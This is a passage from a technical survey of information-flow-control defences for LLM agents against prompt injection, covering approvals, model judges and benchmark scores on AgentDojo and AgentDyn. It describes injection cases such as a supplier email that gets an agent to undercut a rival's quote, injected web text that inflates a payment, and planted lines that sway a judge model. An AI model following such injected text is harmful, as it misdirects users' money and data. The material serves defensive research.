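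*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) identifies a less obvious flaw. Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the labels allow him to submit "Alice's bid plus one", because the result is just as secret as her bid. The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's bid, and Bob wins with the lowest bid that beats Alice's. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a password can get past a badly labelled password checker by having the program submit the stored password as the guess.

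Their remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a value to be endorsed only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this with robust declassification, though it preserves only part of each. Kanniwadi and Myers define nonmalleable information flow by comparing two attackers, one who can alter data they can't read and one who can only replace data with values of their own. A program has the property if the first attacker has no advantage over the second.

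The auction attack is easy to reproduce with an agent. Suppose suppliers A and B email quotes to a buyer, and B writes "we will charge one euro less than your lowest other quote". An agent with both emails in its context can work out the figure and enter it as B's quote, so B undercuts A without seeing A's price. Transparent endorsement blocks this because the agent wrote the figure in a context whose readers are {buyer, A} ∩ {buyer, B} = {buyer}, so B could not have read it. But the same check would reject an honest quote that the agent copied from that context.

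Endorsing B's whole email would not solve the problem. The email passes the test because B knew every word of it, but a planner that trusts it may follow it and do the subtraction for B. Cecchetti and colleagues' examples endorse values such as bids and guesses, which a program only compares, whereas an agent may carry out text it trusts. A safer approach is to have a quarantined model read only B's email and return a number, which the buyer can then endorse. The model could not extract a genuine number from this email, because B never gave one.

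### One approval, or permission for good

An approval can cover much less than an endorsement, but it can override the permitted-flow rule as well as the trusted-action rule. Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to the exact call the reviewer considered, including every argument. The approval leaves the labels unchanged, and the next call that breaks a rule needs its own approval. They call the result an "authorized-and-audited release guarantee" and say it is not general noninterference.

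In practice, no call that breaks a rule runs without a matching approval in the log. A hijacked planner can still propose a harmful call that looks legitimate, such as paying Acme's expected 120 into the attacker's account, and reviewers don't always notice. In Kravchenko and colleagues' design, the reviewer can also be a fixed rule or another model, so a logged approval doesn't always mean a person checked the call.

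Even when the arguments are fixed, the things they refer to can change. If a user approves sharing a folder, the agent or someone else can add files to it afterwards.

With a standing "always allow" rule, the user no longer approves each use. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the risk. A user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, where injected text causes it to use a larger amount. A rule that checks only where the recipient's name came from allows the payment. A user who once clicked "always allow payments to Joe" has set up much the same rule, which still guarantees that the money goes to Joe but doesn't limit the amount. Permission for a whole tool is worse, because after "always allow email", a hijacked planner can send anything the agent can read to anyone.

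Sabelfeld and Sands describe a deliberately naive definition of security that requires two runs with different secrets to look the same to outsiders, unless one of them performs a permitted release. Once a run performs one such release, even a harmless one, the definition allows every other leak in that run. It passes three of their four sanity checks but fails non-occlusion, which requires that a permitted release never mask another leak. An agent that clears the label on its whole context after a single approval has the same flaw.

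### A model as the judge

Some designs use a language model to judge whether each questionable flow is acceptable. Xiang and colleagues think at least some security decisions need this. In one of their examples, an agent tries to download last week's sales, finds that the billing service has retired the address, and proposes a new one. A simple rule can't easily determine whether the new address serves the user's task or adds a risky source of data.

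Xiang and colleagues agree that relying on a model as the judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make crude attacks unlikely to succeed and successful ones difficult. Using a model also allows a new attack, in which someone writes text to influence the judge, such as a line in an email claiming that the finance team has already cleared the transfer. They criticise an existing defence, AgentArmor, because its judge reads raw text from the agent's environment. They would show the judge only a structured description of the proposed change and let it make only a narrow decision.

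If the judge can only refuse calls that the flow rules already allow, the original guarantee still holds, though more legitimate calls will be blocked. The policy is only as reliable as the judge if the judge can allow calls that the rules block.

### Guarantee or audit trail

One objection is that a policy with enough exceptions is just an audit trail. Sabelfeld and Sands propose the principle that adding permitted releases should never make a secure program count as insecure. They accept that more releases therefore weaken the guarantee. In the extreme case, a developer could get a leaky program past the check by marking every leak as intended. A log of who approved a payment is useful, but the money may be gone before anyone reads it.

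Kanniwadi and Myers provide the best answer to this objection. They studied a small language where every exception is an explicit "declassify" or "endorse" command. They proved that any attack on a program that passes their checker has the same effect as one by a much weaker attacker, who can only supply values at endorsements and read the results of declassifications. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the exceptions, because an attacker gains nothing by tampering elsewhere. Kanniwadi and Myers checked the proof by computer, and they cite empirical research suggesting that programmers get this benefit in practice.

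The theorem doesn't apply directly to agents that choose each step as they go, because the checker needs a complete program to examine. Someone still has to judge whether each exception is acceptable, which is realistic for five narrow exceptions. If there are five hundred and nobody reads them, the objection is right.

Five questions help to tell whether a guarantee still means something:

1. Can someone state it without assuming that the model behaves well? "Money goes only to saved payees" passes, and "the agent ignores suspicious invoices" does not.
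2. Can an attacker trigger the exception? This is the concern behind robust declassification.
3. Is the total release bounded? As the 200 emails show, a limit on each use is not enough.
4. Does the permission lapse after use?
5. Can someone audit the exception afterwards, and see what it let through and who allowed it?

The table applies them to the agent whose planner has read the attacker's email. It assumes that the judge in the last row can overrule the flow rules.

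| Relaxation | Holds if the model misbehaves | Attacker can trigger it | Total is bounded | Lapses after use | Can be audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy | yes, for direct copies | yes, through the choice of tools | only by a limit on calls | no | poorly, since the leak looks like normal tool use |
| Typed answers | yes | yes | only with a running count | yes, if each answer needs a new query | yes, if the software logs each query |
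| Release from a trusted context | yes, against attackers but not the model's own errors | no, if the check covers arguments | no | yes | yes |
| Endorsing one item | yes, for all other items | yes, through that item | no | no, it lasts as long as the item is in use | yes |
| Approving one exact call | yes, but only as far as the reviewer is careful | can prompt the request but not grant it | yes, to that call | yes | yes |
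| Standing "always allow" rule | yes, outside the rule | yes | only if the rule sets a cap | no | partly, since nobody decided on each call |
| Model as judge | no | yes, if attacker text reaches the judge | no | yes, if it judges each call afresh | partly, since its stated reasons may be wrong |

A weak exception can often be repaired by adding limits. Suppose the user caps "always allow payments to Joe" at a total of 50 a day and has it expire after 30 days. An attacker can still trigger a payment that no one reviews first, but Joe can receive at most 1,500 he was not owed, even if the attacker controls everything the model does.

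## Task success under strict policies on the AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence on how much flow policies reduce task success comes from AgentDojo, because FIDES, SPA and Prudentia all have published scores on it. These scores depend heavily on how researchers label the benchmark's data and which model they test.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks, set in simulated accounts filled with invented data. The tasks include paying a bill from a named file and booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and they need up to 18 tool calls each.

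A short program marks each task as passed or failed by checking the agent's answer and any changes to the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo also includes 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to email out a security code. Pairing each goal with every user task in the same suite gives 629 attack cases. Researchers usually measure how much a defence reduces task success by running the 97 user tasks with no attack present.

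### Labels drawn from the attacks

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, including the integrity rule that treats any field targeted by an AgentDojo attack as untrusted. They chose these labels to set a clear baseline and acknowledge that more permissive ones were possible.

This rule can make the measured loss too large, because it makes the policy block payments based on a file even if the user wrote that file.

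Treating a field as trusted because no attack targets it can also understate the loss in task success. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates counted as trusted, but the subject lines didn't. GPT-4o decided that a large amount looked suspicious, changed the password without reading any subject lines, and passed. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a label based on who controls the data could have blocked the password change.

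The same attacks were also used to assign the labels and to test security. A defence that stops all of them has therefore passed an easier test than one that includes attacks on fields the designers had assumed were safe.

### Scores with GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues published these completion rates in 2025, averaged over five runs without attacks. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four suites. Models newer than GPT-4o handle hidden variables much better.

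| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The policy checks lowered the plain agent's score most in Slack, by 73 points, and in banking, by 61, because untrusted data soon tainted its context.

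In travel, the checks do not lower the plain agent's success rate, which rises from 70 to 73 percent, within the variation between runs. This is because many travel tasks need only tools that the policy treats more leniently, and none of these tasks sends data to someone who may not read it. The policy requires a trusted context for sending money or reserving a hotel. But it allows the agent to send a message or create a calendar event even from a tainted context, provided that everyone who receives the data may read it and the text contains no untrusted link.

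FIDES did worse than the plain agent on the travel tasks because they all require some model to read untrusted text, such as hotel reviews. FIDES hides that text, so its score depended on how well GPT-4o could work with variables and a quarantined model.

### Machinery, policy and model error

With GPT-4o, moving from the plain agent to FIDES with checks lowered task success by an average of 34.3 points across the suites. Hiding data in variables accounts for 23.7 of those points, more than twice the 10.6 lost to enforcing the policy. Weighting the suites by their number of tasks gives losses of 20.8 and 9.3 points, a similar split.

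However, the split depends on which change comes first. If the plain agent gets the policy checks first, they lower task success by 42.4 points, and adding variable hiding then raises it by about 8. Variable hiding therefore lowers task success for an unrestricted agent but raises it for one that has to obey a policy. The comparison with the policy checks already in place is more useful to a developer who has decided to enforce the policy.

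Costa and colleagues say in their introduction that the machinery lowers completion by only 6.3 percent, but they don't say there that the figure is for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as their evaluation section shows. With o1, mean completion across the suites was 84.0 percent for the plain agent, 77.6 percent for FIDES without policy checks and 60.8 percent with them. The machinery therefore lowered completion by about 6 points and the policy by about 17 more, whereas with GPT-4o the machinery had the larger effect. A likely reason is that GPT-4o often failed before it reached a call that the policy would have blocked, while o1 got that far.

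Overall, o1 raised FIDES's score with checks by almost 11 points. Costa and colleagues expect a perfect model to complete every task that is not data-dependent, because their policies ignore the labels on arguments. The gap between the scores and the share of such tasks therefore indicates how much further a better model could go.

| Suite | Tasks that are not data-dependent | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 |
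|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, o1 nearly reaches this level, so the policy causes most of the remaining loss there. In workspace and travel, o1 falls 30 and 22 points short, mostly because of its own errors.

The first column is an approximate upper limit, since an agent can pass some data-dependent tasks by guessing. A looser policy could also raise the limit. Typed answers, such as yes or no, make some data-dependent tasks possible, but the version of FIDES in these tests did not include them.

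### How the tasks failed

Costa and colleagues went through the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o by hand. They describe the causes but don't count them.

The policies blocked some tasks by design, such as banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other failures came from the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o listed all the channels anyway, which tainted the context. It also confused variable names, which delayed the work or led to the wrong action, and it used the quarantined model correctly in only some runs.

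In one failed workspace task, the user wanted a password reset link, and the planning model returned the wrong one because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest giving the planning model access to the labels so it can look for a link from a trusted address.

The paper describes most of the failures as intended. That is hard to reconcile with its averages, since FIDES failed 39 percent of tasks with the checks off and 50 percent with them on. The claim and the averages may be compatible if the policy often blocked runs that would have failed anyway.

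### Reruns on newer models

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the experiment for their February 2026 paper, using the same policies and several newer models. In the table, "calls approved" is the result if a person approves every call that breaks a rule, which is close to turning the checks off. "No approvals" counts a task as completed only if none of its calls broke a rule.

| Model | Plain agent, calls approved | FIDES, calls approved | FIDES, no approvals | Prudentia, no approvals |
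|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 56.3% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 64.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 75.7% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 78.9% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With the three reasoning models, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than the plain agent when a person approved its calls, so the machinery itself no longer reduced task success. The policy still reduced it by 14 to 23 points.

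Prudentia recovers much of that. It shows the planning model each tool's policy and the label on the model's own context, and requires the model to justify opening a variable. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without approvals as the plain agent did with unlimited approvals. Its success rate rose to 80.0 percent when a person approved its calls, so the policy was still blocking some work.

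Prudentia seems to need a strong model, since it did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o. It also uses much more computing. Kolluri and colleagues estimated monetary costs only for GPT-4o, where a task cost roughly four to ten times as much with Prudentia as with a plain agent that tracks labels. They had not tried to reduce Prudentia's cost.

The plain GPT-4o agent scored 72.2 percent here, compared with about 82 percent in the 2025 experiment when each task counts equally. This ten-point gap for the same model is as large as some of the losses researchers attribute to a policy, so scores are comparable only within one experiment. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model, and a stronger model may score higher still.

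The loss in task success varies widely among other designs. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared defences using GPT-4o-mini, a small model that completed 63.5 percent of tasks with no defence. With CaMeL, which fixes its plan before it reads any data, the model completed 30.0 percent. With two programs that scan text for injected instructions, it completed only 40.6 and 43.3 percent, although these programs offer no guarantee. With the AgentSys system, it completed 64.4 percent, and 0.78 percent of attacks succeeded. AgentSys returns data to the main agent only as structured values, but these can still contain an attacker's text, and a language model decides whether to allow some risky calls.

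Task success also depends on the choice of policy. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a monitor that records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Developers write rules over that record. Palumbo and colleagues report that agents on AgentDojo completed substantially more tasks with FORGE than with information flow control, at about the same level of security.

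### Attacks that the checks stopped

The strict policies that lowered task success also greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has, and corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand.

| Agent | Mean completion without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 84.3% | 152 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 60.6% | 21 |
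| Plain agent with policy checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50.0% | 0 |

Hiding the data was enough to stop most of the attacks. The other 21 succeeded because the planning model could still open an untrusted variable and act on its contents.

A much simpler defence, the tool filter, allowed 20 attacks. It makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any data, so an agent that is only summarising emails has no tool for sending them. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the filter fails when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17 percent of their cases.

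The zeros in the table depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's program counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues excluded them because the engine had blocked the call. For other agents, they also excluded actions that the policy allows and injections that change only what the agent writes. One such injection makes the agent tell the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. That could mislead someone who wanted travel advice, but these policies aren't designed to prevent it.

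Attacks also narrowed the plain agent's lead over FIDES with checks from 34 points to 22. When injected text was present, the plain agent's mean completion rate fell to 72.0 percent, while FIDES with checks stayed at about 50 percent.

### Limits of the benchmark

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short. In Kolluri and colleagues' logs, a plain GPT-4o agent that tracked labels averaged 2.9 to 4.5 turns per task, depending on the suite. Every task also starts with a fresh context. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't cover users who give an agent several tasks in one session, which is where label creep should do the most damage. But longer tasks are harder for any agent. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent completed 44.5 percent of short tasks and 19.1 percent of long ones. AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks are a better test of how agents handle long tasks.

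FIDES may also have had an advantage in the workspace suite, because Costa and colleagues adjusted its instructions using workspace tasks and GPT-4o, then reused them everywhere else. FIDES reduced GPT-4o's task success least in workspace, but this may also be because many workspace tasks are easy to do with hidden variables.

Agents pass some AgentDojo tasks by luck. Costa and colleagues tested a simpler agent that hides untrusted data and has no way to read it. It should fail every travel task, but with GPT-4o and no policy checks it passed 43 percent of them. They attribute such passes to guesses, incomplete checks by AgentDojo, and tasks that require no action. With o1, the same agent passed only 2 percent. A difference of a few points between two agents on the travel tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

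A more basic problem is that the plain agent gets full marks even when it completes a task unsafely. If it pays a genuine bill by doing whatever the file says, it passes, even though it would have paid a forged bill the same way. Part of the apparent loss under a flow policy comes from tasks that the plain agent completed only by taking this risk.

Even without an attacker, an agent can also complete a task while handling data unsafely, and a score based on completion alone would miss this. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test in which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave three agents 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks. A language model scored correctness and data handling against separate checklists. People who rechecked a sample agreed with at least 95 percent of the model's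 verdicts at each institute. The report covers neither AgentDojo nor flow control.

In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which are confidential. Singapore ran each of three agents ten times on this task. Two of them met all the correctness criteria in every run but did not meet all the safety criteria in any run. Across the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct in 38.3 percent of runs but both correct and safe in only 16.7 percent. Another was fully correct in 58.3 percent, and all of those runs were safe.

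A flow policy with accurate reader lists would have kept the supplier's details from the customer. But if the agent had read the supplier's messages to find out about the delay, a label on the whole context would also have blocked the delivery update. AgentDojo's scoring would count the blocked update as a failed task, with no credit for preventing the leak.

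## Losses on long, open-ended and multi-agent tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are short, and a good model can plan most of them before it opens any email. A strict policy has more chances to interfere with longer tasks, because more restricted data enters the context and more of the work depends on what the agent finds along the way. There is less evidence about longer tasks, and part of it comes from a simulation that ran no agent.

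### Sixty tasks with surprises

Li and colleagues divided AgentDyn's 60 tasks equally among shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent can't fully plan any of the tasks in advance. The average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from instead of 20. Every task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent is bound to encounter. For example, an agent might have to request an invoice through a web form and then find the invoice in an email that arrives later.

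These are some of the completion rates without attacks. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
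| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.9% |

With GPT-4o, the undefended agent finished 32 tasks, DRIFT 18, Progent 4 and CaMeL none. CaMeL also finished none with the other eleven models, for a total of 720 failures across all twelve models.

Li and colleagues put mostly older models in their main comparison because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack text. None of the models in the table is still current. The two newest resist these attacks fairly well without defences, so on this benchmark the defences lowered their scores by at least 43 points and added little protection. The defences would help more against a better attacker, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models.

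### A program with no step for the surprise

CaMeL is the only one of these defences that tracks labels. Its planning model writes a whole program before it reads any data. According to Girrens and Wang, each value in the program has a label recording where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, software checks these labels against a policy written for that tool. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, the policy for sending money requires that only the user specify the recipient, and that the recipient be allowed to see everything in the call.

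The planning model never sees the values that its program handles, so it can't respond to them. Suppose the user asks for a particular light bulb and a copy of the invoice. The program might run like this:

1. Find the bulb in the shop and store it as #bulb.
2. Check out with #bulb and store the shop's reply as #order.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the order number from #order.
4. Request the invoice for that number.

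In AgentDyn, the shop may reply at step 2 that the user must first verify their account with a one-time code it has emailed them, so there is no order number to extract. An ordinary agent would read the reply, find the code in the inbox, enter it and check out again. The program has no such steps, and the model that could add them isn't told they are needed. A more capable model helps only if it predicts the shop's rule.

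The program could include a branch for shops that ask for a code. But *Kaer* (2026), a paper on replanning in teams of agents, points out that a plan fixed before execution has to account for every possible course of events. If each of seven steps can go normally or in three other ways, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible runs. The program could deal with each surprise and return to the main line, so 21 handlers might be enough, but it is hard to know all 21 surprises in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes failing software tests. Its next step depends on the error log, and every fix changes the next log. They add that branches let an attacker influence which path the program takes.

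Sometimes the request doesn't even say what the task is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDyn's tasks by how much the user specifies. In 12, the user gives both the action and its details. In 30, the user names the action but leaves the details to the data. In the other 18, the user names no action. For example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about a code repository, and no fixed list of calls would be right for every email John might have sent.

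That still leaves 42 tasks in which the user did name the action, and CaMeL failed those too. Unexpected events during the tasks can explain many of these failures, but probably not all. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each suite. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Evolution Under Fire* with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, and it again finished 0 of 60 tasks with each. They also had the user directly request each of the benchmark's 28 attack goals, which are deliberately simple. The undefended agents completed 28 and 27 of them, while CaMeL completed 13 with either model. CaMeL therefore worked in these environments, but it failed more than half of a set of requests that should seldom need a new plan. Tool policies or a poor fit with the benchmark may partly explain why it finished none of the 60 tasks.

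The zero also doesn't estimate what CaMeL would lose in ordinary use, because AgentDyn leaves out the tasks that suit CaMeL. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes web agents that, like CaMeL, write a program before they read any untrusted page. It concludes that these agents can support many web tasks, but not those in which the page has to supply the operations. If a share *s* of someone's work needs replanning and the agent fails all of it, the agent can complete at most 1 − *s* of the work. By Li and colleagues' count, *s* is about 6 percent in AgentDojo, and it is 100 percent in AgentDyn by design.

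### Permissions and plans that fall behind

Progent restricts tool calls instead of labeling data. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. For the light bulb, it might allow the shopping tools but not the inbox, since the request doesn't mention email, and then the agent couldn't fetch the code. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning accurate permissions when there were many tools, and that the errors built up so that late in a task it blocked almost every useful tool.

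This explanation assumes that Progent updates its rules during the task, but Wang and colleagues report that the released version for AgentDyn has updates turned off by default. With that setting, Progent finished 3 tasks with one model and 4 with the other. If Li and colleagues also used the default, their 6.7 percent measures a fixed set of permissions and provides little evidence of how well updating works.

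*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan but lets the agent depart from it. A planner reads only the user's request and writes the shortest list of tool calls it expects, with a checklist of arguments for each. When the agent tries a call that isn't in the plan, a validator model checks what kind of tool it uses. Calls that only read data go through. If a call changes data or affects other people, the validator judges whether it serves the user's request, and if it doesn't, the agent asks the user. Another model removes any instructions in tool results that conflict with the request.

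On AgentDojo, this flexibility recovered most of what the fixed plan had lost. GPT-4o-mini completed 63.6 percent of tasks with no defence, 43.2 percent when it had to follow the plan, and 58.5 percent when the validator could approve changes. Allowing changes also raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.1 to 5.4 percent. Adding the step that removes conflicting instructions lowered it to 1.4 percent.

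DRIFT recovered much less on AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the initial plan. In the light bulb example, DRIFT would let the agent open the inbox, because that is a read. But entering the code is not a read, so the validator has to accept it as part of buying a bulb. In a task with several such actions, the validator has to accept each one.

Hao Li led both the DRIFT and AgentDyn papers, so Wang and colleagues' independent test of DRIFT is a useful check. With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT completed 9 of 60 tasks, close to the 11 in the AgentDyn paper. With the Qwen model it completed none, although the undefended agent completed 41. DRIFT's performance also dropped sharply with GPT-5.1. A defence built from several prompts to a model can fail when the model changes, even if its policy is sound.

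### Telling agents not to ask

Agents on AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected happened, for example before using a one-time code. No user was there to answer, so the agents failed those tasks. Li and colleagues added a line to the agents' standing instructions telling them to complete every task without requesting confirmation.

This means the benchmark tests how agents work when nobody is available to consult. The undefended agent's score rises because it now carries on where it would have checked with someone, and it isn't penalized for acting on an instruction it hasn't verified. A defended agent gains less because its own software can still refuse the call, and the usual remedy for a refusal is to ask the user. In the DRIFT paper's experiments, Li and colleagues counted every such question as a rejected call. Some of the 23-point gap between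 the undefended agent and DRIFT with GPT-4o therefore comes from questions that a user could have answered in a product.

Having a user available would help CaMeL less, because approval only lets through calls that a policy has blocked. If the program never contained the call, the user would have to explain about the code and start the task again.

The comparison also provides little evidence about flow control in general. Progent restricts tools and DRIFT relies on plans and a model's judgement, so neither score measures the losses that labels cause. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES or Prudentia, which use labels but choose each step as they go, so they can react to a shop's reply.

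Defences that don't track information flow also did badly. With ProtectAI, which scans tool results for injected instructions, GPT-4o completed no tasks because the scanner couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports a better result for a monitor that checks which parts of the context influenced an action. It kept completion at 48.3 percent and stopped every attack. But with Wang and colleagues' repaired copy of that monitor, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 53 of 560 tasks under attack, compared with 202 under attack with no defence. Small differences between defences on the 60 hand-written tasks mean little, because each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

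### Labels spreading through a team

CaMeL's failures on AgentDyn seem to come mostly from its fixed program. Label creep is a different problem that affects agents that are free to change their plans. In November 2026, Gregory and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated label creep in teams of agents.

The model represents a team as a graph in which each agent is a point and lines connect agents that can talk to each other. A task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulation assigns the calls to agents at random and marks some as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call takes on the sensitive label, and so does any agent that receives or passes on a message from it. Agents remember what they have seen, and nothing lowers a label. These assumptions are deliberately strict, and methods for undoing label creep would change the results.

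A small chain shows the effect. Agent A can talk to B, and B can talk to C, but A and C have no direct link. The team has five calls to make:

| Call | Agents with a sensitive label afterwards | Made under a sensitive label? |
|---|---|---|
| B looks up hotel prices | none | no |
| A reads the payroll | A | yes |
| C drafts a budget from the payroll, which A sends through B | A, B, C | yes |
| B books the hotel | A, B, C | yes |
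| C posts the meeting agenda | A, B, C | yes |

Gregory and colleagues measure loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. Here it is 4/5. The hotel booking doesn't involve salaries, but it counts toward the loss because B passed the payroll on and still has it in memory. If A could talk to C directly, B would not pick up the sensitive label, and the loss would fall to 3/5. They call the 20-point difference excess loss, meaning loss that a better layout would avoid. B could also have booked the hotel before it passed on the payroll. The simulation runs the calls in many valid orders, mostly sampled at random, so its averages don't show how much an agent could reduce its loss by doing the non-sensitive work first.

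In the main experiment, Gregory and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each through teams arranged in different ways, with five agents making the calls. Denser networks, those with more of the possible direct links, lost less. Across only nine layouts, the rank correlation between density and loss reached −0.96, where −1 would mean that every denser layout had a lower loss than every sparser one. With four sensitive calls per task, excess loss was about 5 points when everything passed through a central coordinator and about 3 points in a ring.

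Larger teams also lost less, because each extra agent is a separate context. In the example, suppose A and C have a direct link and a new agent, D, posts the agenda. Only the payroll and budget calls are then sensitive, and the loss is 2/5. But larger teams can have more links to monitor. If every agent is linked to every other, a team of five has 10 links and a team of twenty has 190.

Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents reduced the loss further. If one agent reads both the payroll and the health records, the others can work for longer without taking in sensitive data. But grouping the tools this way helped the ideal layout more than the others, so the excess loss of the poorer layouts rose. The benefit depends on the agents that hold these tools being able to send their results directly to whoever needs them.

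Gregory and colleagues did not run a language model or measure whether any task succeeded. Their "utility loss" counts calls that a policy might block, including many that it would allow. Reading the payroll counts as a loss even when that is what the user wanted. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss can't be below 50 percent under any layout. The measure can also understate the harm, since one blocked call is enough to ruin a task. It is useful for comparing layouts, but it doesn't predict completion rates.

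### Labels that outlast a request

If an agent keeps its memory between requests, labels from earlier requests can restrict what it does in later ones. SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, limits this by attaching labels to stored values instead of to the planner's whole context.

After each request, SPA saves every result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description. The planner for the next request sees only the descriptions, so a stored email doesn't taint work that never uses it. If Monday's invoice looks relevant on Tuesday, the planner writes a step that retrieves it. The value comes back with its original label, so an untrusted account number stays untrusted.

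SPA's plans can include branches and loops, but SPA stops if the checks reject a plan or a tool fails. It doesn't try to repair the plan, because an attacker could then use error messages or tool results to shape the next attempt.

Girrens and Wang tested memory by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into episodes of two to five requests, in which later requests need earlier results. SPA, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano, completed 62.5 percent of these episodes without flow checks and 35.3 percent with them. The checks rejected the plan in about 45 percent of runs.

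Memory itself worked fairly well. When a request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, SPA retrieved it 95.4 percent of the time without flow checks and 89.9 percent with them. Hiding the stored values from the planner lowered completion only slightly, from 65.9 to 62.5 percent in the version without checks.

Splitting each task into several requests hardly changed the share of its successes that the agent kept under the flow policy. With every task counted equally, the share was 54 percent for split tasks and 53 percent for single requests. This suggests that labels on separate values don't do much extra harm just by lasting longer. But the episodes were short, the agent's memory was wiped after each one, and the requests within an episode all belonged to one job. An assistant that gathers months of email could fare worse, particularly if it labels its whole context rather than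 separate values.

### What length adds

Long tasks are hard even without a policy, so only the additional losses should be attributed to one. When Li and colleagues ran undefended GPT-4o on AgentDyn with attacks present, it completed every two-step task but only 23.6 percent of tasks that took more than ten steps.

There is some evidence of such losses. In the DRIFT paper's experiments on AgentDojo, fixed and adjustable plans did about equally well on tasks of up to two steps. From three steps on, success fell sharply with the fixed plan and held steady with the adjustable one. AgentDyn's suites point the same way for GPT-4o. Each has 20 tasks:

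| Suite | Average steps | Finished with no defence | With DRIFT | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 9.3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GitHub | 6.3 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Daily life | 6.25 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The undefended agent did nearly as well in shopping as elsewhere, but with DRIFT it lost most of its shopping successes. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DRIFT finished 6 shopping tasks and the undefended agent finished 7. Shopping also has the most tools and applications, and either could be the real cause of the losses.

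The simulation also gives a reason to expect losses even when an agent can replan freely. With one sensitive call per task, excess loss grew as Gregory and colleagues lengthened the tasks from 4 calls to 20, except in layouts that let agents that needed each other's results communicate directly. Together, the benchmark and the simulation suggest that scores on three-step tasks understate the losses from strict policies on long ones, both because a longer task is more likely to need a step that nobody planned and because a label picked up early can restrict more later calls. Neither the benchmark nor the simulation gives a rate at which completion falls with task length under a flow policy.

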